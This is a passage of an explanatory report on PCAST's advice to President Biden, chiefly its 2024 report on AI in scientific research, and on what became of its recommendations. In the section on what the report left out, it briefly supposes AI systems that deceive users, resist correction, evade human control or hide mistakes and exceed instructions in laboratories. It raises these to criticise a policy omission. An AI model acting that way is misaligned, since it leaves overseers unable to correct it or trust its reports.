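The council made four main recommendations. First, each sector should set a minimum level of service that it must maintain in a crisis, such as a limit on how many people can lose water and for how many days. The council did not propose the numbers. Operators would test themselves against these goals and report the results. Second, the government should create a classified map of critical infrastructure and its weak points, called a national observatory, and coordinate research better. Third, the government should give the agencies responsible for each sector more staff and clearer authority, and let the Cyber Safety Review Board investigate major incidents much as federal investigators examine plane crashes.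 Fourth, company boards and executives should put more time and money into resilience.

The council expected the government's costs to be modest and thought agencies could meet many of the goals by changing their priorities. This looks optimistic, since the council also wanted several agencies to hire more people. It acknowledged that regulated sectors were arguably better defended, but preferred to start with voluntary reporting and have the government seek legal power to enforce disclosure. It rejected federal support for cyber insurance because companies might invest less in their own protection if they expected a rescue.

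The group said that many organizations may depend on a few suppliers for cloud services and software, which Horvitz's and Venables's employers sell. But it proposed working with those suppliers and considering using a wider range of them, rather than writing new rules for them.

An appendix covered AI. The group expected hostile states and criminals to use AI to design complicated attacks much faster, and defenders to use it to detect and counter them. It urged defenders to adopt AI quickly rather than rely only on keeping the technology away from attackers. It also called for a dedicated study of what AI would let adversaries do. The group's own reasoning implies that fast adoption adds risk, since every new AI tool is another computer system that can fail.

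The government began to act on at least one recommendation within seven months. The council had asked OSTP to work on a national research plan with the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program, or NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research. On September 26, 2024, NITRD asked the public for input on such a plan and cited the council's report. The council wrote in its farewell letter that the Department of Homeland Security and industry leaders were also advancing its performance goals, but did not report any results.

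### The statutory reviews

The council's two statutory roles required it to review federal nanotechnology and computing research. It delivered the nanotechnology review in August 2023 and the computing review, which covered the NITRD program, in December 2024. According to the council, the law calls for a computing review every three years, but the reviews have run late. Trump's first-term council published the previous one, PCAST's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program Review* (2021), and the one before that dated from 2015.

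Perlmutter and Press, with Dally and three academics from outside the council, led PCAST's *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024). The review judged the program useful and cost-effective but outdated. Agencies were reporting their computing budgets in categories that better suited the technology of a decade earlier. The review called for new categories, with separate figures for research on a technology and research that only uses it. For AI, this would show how much the government spends on improving the technology and how much on applying it to other problems.

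Congress created the NITRD program in 1991 because of high-performance computing. The reviewers thought AI could prove more important than that, and as important to society as the internet. They urged NITRD's coordinating office to get more involved in the government's new AI work. But they delivered this advice less than seven weeks before Biden left office, so his administration had little time to act on it.

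### How much of the work was about AI?

Only one of the 19 items, 14 of which were reports, was devoted to AI. This was the April 2024 report on AI in research. At least three others discussed AI at some length: the cyber-physical report, the computing review and the farewell letter. All four came out in the council's last year. Counting the two semiconductor documents would bring the total to six, but they were about chips in general.

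The list probably understates the council's interest in AI, because it leaves out private conversations. In their farewell letter, the members told Biden they had "particularly enjoyed our discussions with you about AI," and they singled out no other subject this way.

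## What did the council tell the president about AI?

The council gave its main advice on AI in a 62-page report, released in April 2024, on how scientists could use the technology. A year earlier, its members had instead set out to study how generative AI could spread disinformation and damage public trust.

### From disinformation to science

Biden discussed AI with the council at the White House on April 4, 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, said AI could help with disease and climate change but might also harm society, the economy and national security. He said technology companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe before releasing them. He asked Congress for a law that would mainly address privacy but would also require companies to put health and safety first. When a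 reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." The discussion that followed was private, according to *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023).

On May 13 the council announced a working group on generative AI, led by Greene and Tao. The other members were Dally, Horvitz, Levin, Perlmutter, Press, Su and Venables, so the group included everyone on the council whose field was close to AI. In its notice, PCAST invited the public to send up to five pages of ideas on five questions:

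- How can people get trustworthy information, and check where a picture, recording or text really came from?
- How should society deal with people who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe?
- Which technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
- How can citizens still reach their elected representatives if AI floods them with messages?
- How can everyone, including leaders, learn to recognize AI-generated fakes?

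The notice also mentioned drug design, bias, privacy and intellectual property, but none of the questions did. The deadline was August 1, although COSSA's *PCAST Discusses AI Implications*, a newsletter item for social scientists, gave it as December 31.

Six outside experts spoke to the council on May 19, three about science and three about society. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's 3D shape in seconds, while laboratory work can take years. His team had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted AI to enhance what people can do. She cited research in which language models made contact center workers 14% more productive on average, with the least skilled gaining the most. Both were optimistic, but Hassabis called for responsible use, and Li warned about bias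 and industry's growing dominance of AI research.

The speakers on society were more worried. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued that automation had held down the wages of less educated Americans since about 1980 because it took away their tasks without creating new ones. He feared that AI would do the same. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, was concerned about democracy. Her team had used an AI model to write letters about guns, health and schools and sent them to about 7,200 state legislators. PCAST's minutes record only that few replied, but in the published study, legislators answered AI-written letters almost as often as letters written by students, which suggests they could not easily tell the two apart.

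Li and Acemoglu both wanted AI that makes people better at their work, but Acemoglu thought the industry was moving in a different direction and that only "a significant regulatory shock" would change that. The council later adopted their goal but did not propose such a shock.

The council briefed Biden again in San Francisco on September 27. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) named AI and health care as the two priorities for the discussion. He spoke of AI's "profound risk," said 15 companies had begun to carry out voluntary safety commitments, and promised executive action that fall. He also said he had just heard how AI could transform research. The reporter Michael Collins (2023) listed 14 participants from the council in *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023*. They included five of the working group's nine members: Greene, Tao, Levin,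 Perlmutter and Horvitz. Of these five, only Horvitz came from an AI company.

On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the council 180 days to report on AI's potential role in research on major societal and global challenges, what might get in the way, and which practices would keep that use of AI responsible. The deadline fell on Saturday, April 27, 2024. The council voted on the report on April 23, and it came out on Monday, April 29 (White House, *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research*, 2024).

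The most likely reason the council changed subjects is that Biden divided up the work. The same order gave the problem of fake content to the Commerce Department. Its standards institute, NIST, published a draft report on labeling and detecting such content the day the council's report came out. Biden's remark in September suggests that the council had already begun to focus on research while his staff was preparing the order.

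None of the council's 19 reports, letters and statements is devoted to disinformation, and its AI report leaves the authenticity of images and video to others. But the group had done some work on the subject. At least four of the 18 outside experts it consulted for the report specialized in telling real media from fake, including the head of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative.

### Five findings and five recommendations

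In PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), the council set three goals: to empower human scientists, to use AI responsibly and to share basic AI resources. It expected each goal to help with the others. For example, shared computing would let more scientists learn to use AI well, and their results would justify spending more on it. The council then paired five findings with five recommendations, shortened here:

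| Finding | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Many researchers cannot get access to advanced AI models | Share AI resources more widely, above all by fully funding NAIRR |
| Cutting-edge research needs high-quality data | Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data |
| AI brings universities, companies and government together | Support basic and applied AI research across these sectors |
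| AI can give unreliable or harmful results without proper checks | Adopt principles of responsible use at every stage of research |
| AI and human experts do best together | Encourage new ways of working with AI assistance |

The council's most expensive request was the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data. The National Science Foundation had launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot that relied on donated resources. The council cited a federal task force's estimate that a full version would cost about $500 million a year for six years, and noted that Congress had not yet dedicated any money to it. The council feared that the lack of such a resource would lead to an "AI monoculture," in which scientists depend on a few companies' models and miss better answers.

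Federal data would cost less to share, but protecting it would be harder. The council suggested releasing only totals and averages, adding a controlled amount of random noise, or creating artificial data sets with similar statistics. It acknowledged that none of these methods guarantees privacy.

The council warned that funders of research with companies should check that a company's commercial incentives fit the project's public goals, and should settle at the start who would own the results.

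The council wanted funding agencies to consider requiring every researcher who uses AI to submit a plan for using it responsibly. The plan would list risks such as bias, leaked personal data or results that nobody can reproduce, and explain who supervises any automated process. Agencies would supply examples to limit the paperwork. This was the closest the council came to proposing a new rule, and it would have applied to scientists, not AI companies.

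In its last recommendation, the council wanted agencies to fund experiments with AI-assisted research without making them compulsory. It also wanted universities and journals to give more recognition to work such as building a good data set.

### Two examples: chips and weather

The council illustrated its case with examples from seven areas of science. In chip design, engineers assemble circuits from a library of thousands of small standard parts called cells. Each time the industry moves to smaller components, they have to redraw the library, which can take about 80 person-months. A new AI tool groups similar problems, then uses trial and error to correct layouts that break the manufacturing rules. According to PCAST, it cut the work by a factor of more than a thousand, which would leave two or three days. That saving applies to one step, and for chip design as a whole the council hoped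 to need a tenth of the labor. The main text does not mention that the tool came from Nvidia, Dally's employer.

The weather example is about both speed and detail. The National Weather Service's global model uses a grid with a spacing of about 13 kilometers. An advanced climate model from the Energy Department has a finer spacing of 3 kilometers, but it takes weeks on a supercomputer to produce one possible version of the next ten years, which is not enough to show how likely a disaster is.

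An AI model trained on local weather and geography can add detail to a coarse simulation, down to 1 kilometer or less, thousands of times faster than traditional methods. Scientists could then generate hundreds or thousands of possible futures and count how many include, say, a storm surge that floods a particular town. AI can also produce a week-long global weather forecast in seconds, although the system the council cited used a coarser, 31-kilometer grid and needed a traditional model to supply the starting conditions.

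The council was careful about these limits but then predicted that being caught off guard by extreme weather would become "a thing of the past." That was too confident, because even a perfect forecast does not help people who never receive it or cannot leave.

### Doubts at the meeting

The council approved the report unanimously on April 23, 2024, after an hour-long online meeting. The council's minutes show that the people who wrote it disagreed on some points.

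Tao's first example of AI's success was its prediction of millions of new, stable materials. The report gave a figure of nearly half a million likely stable candidates, based on a Google DeepMind paper that reported about 380,000. Later in the meeting, Greene said nobody in her field, which includes superconductors, believed that DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. Two weeks earlier, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri had reported "scant evidence" that the predicted compounds were new, credible and useful.

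Tao replied that laboratory experiments would ultimately settle the question. He and Greene could both be right, because a material can be stable without being useful. According to the report, nobody has ever designed a superconductor by prediction. But the report leaves out Greene's doubt about DeepMind, which would have helped Biden judge the example.

Members raised three other issues:

- Dally warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI because it was investing too little. He wanted NAIRR funded immediately and pointed to India's plan to spend $1.2 billion on AI infrastructure.
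- Horvitz said scientists had to look for possible harms themselves, whether or not the models they used were open. He expected OSTP, the National Security Council and NIST to deal with tools for screening DNA orders. OSTP published its screening framework six days later.
- Tao recommended pairing AI with formal verification, the kind of computer checking he had done with Lean.

Press was more relaxed about checking. He had asked a language model to write code for analyzing census data, then to write code that looked for bias in the results. He considered current AI tools ethically neutral and able to check themselves. Tao's method is safer because a model checking its own work may miss the same problem twice, while verification software works independently of the model.

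### What the report left out

The council warned Biden about false but convincing answers, bias, privacy, copyright, energy use and malicious people. Its most serious warning was that protein-designing AI could help someone create a new toxin or a more dangerous disease, on purpose or by accident. It recommended screening, monitoring and a quick response, and stricter oversight of some research on pathogens. But it thought the greater risk would be "not seizing the opportunity to lead the world" in understanding and using AI.

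The council did not discuss people losing control of advanced AI, or whether a capable system might deceive its users, resist correction or pursue goals nobody had given it. It mentioned fully autonomous AI mainly to say that science fiction often portrays it, and that replacing human creativity was not the outcome the council wanted. The omission is striking because Horvitz had signed the statement on extinction risk a year earlier.

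There is a good case that the council's report should have discussed what could go wrong if AI systems became much more capable. The council was the president's most senior group of outside scientists, and this was its only report devoted to AI. It also recommended giving more researchers access to powerful models and letting AI run more laboratory work. The main safeguard it proposed was expert supervision, which works only if the expert can tell when the system is wrong.

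The council's defense is that Biden had asked it a narrower question. It said other agencies would cover national security, jobs, education, criminal justice, copyright and authentic content under the same order. Biden had also told the Commerce Department to collect safety information from companies training the most powerful models, which the order defined to include systems that could evade human control through deception. Another federal panel, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), had published a statement on AI and existential risk in October 2023, according to an archived list from NAIAC (2025).

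This defense works for jobs and disinformation, but less well for loss of control. The council did not list loss of control among the matters it left to others, and Biden had asked it how to use AI responsibly in research. A section on AI agents that hide mistakes or exceed their instructions in a laboratory would have fit that request.

### What happened to the recommendations

On May 6, 2024, officials presented the report alongside NAIRR's first 35 awards of computing time. The White House listed 26 contributors from the AI industry and related organizations, including the employers of Dally, Horvitz, Su and Venables.

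NAIRR continued under President Trump, but on a much smaller scale than the council wanted. A bill to establish it permanently, the CREATE AI Act, did not pass in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR. NSF then offered up to $35 million over five years for a center to run it. That is at most about $7 million a year, compared with the task force's $500 million, although the center would mostly coordinate computing rather than buy it.

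Progress on federal data was mixed. The Action Plan called for a public portal to NSF's secure data project, one of the pilots the council had wanted to expand. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the Energy Department to use federal scientific data to train AI models for research. But in May 2025 the government's weather agency had stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters. The council had used that database to show what extreme weather costs, and wanted researchers to have more data like it.

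In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, the clearest example of the cooperation the council had recommended.

The council's advice on responsible use fared worst. The council had wanted researchers' plans to follow Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's guide to managing AI risks. The Trump administration dropped the blueprint and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health adopted a rule that it will not consider grant applications if AI has written a substantial part of them, but the rule does not cover how scientists use AI in the research itself.

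### Is AI still the scientist's assistant?

In 2024 the council saw AI as an assistant to scientists. It considered current tools "still quite weak" at creativity, analysis and strategy, and thought automated laboratories would need expert supervision for decades. *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) also stressed the council's message that AI should support scientists, not replace them.

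This description has become outdated fastest in mathematics. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company had given it about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). People chose the problems, but the model did much of the work that the council had expected mathematicians to direct.

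Tao's advice about checking has held up better. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, the kind of mistake formal verification is meant to catch.

AI is also taking over some of the judgment in research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments, drew the conclusions, and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. These experiments ran entirely on computers, so they do not show that AI could direct a chemistry laboratory equally well.

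The council's description still fits weather forecasting. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are now as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts, but that human forecasters still make the final decisions.
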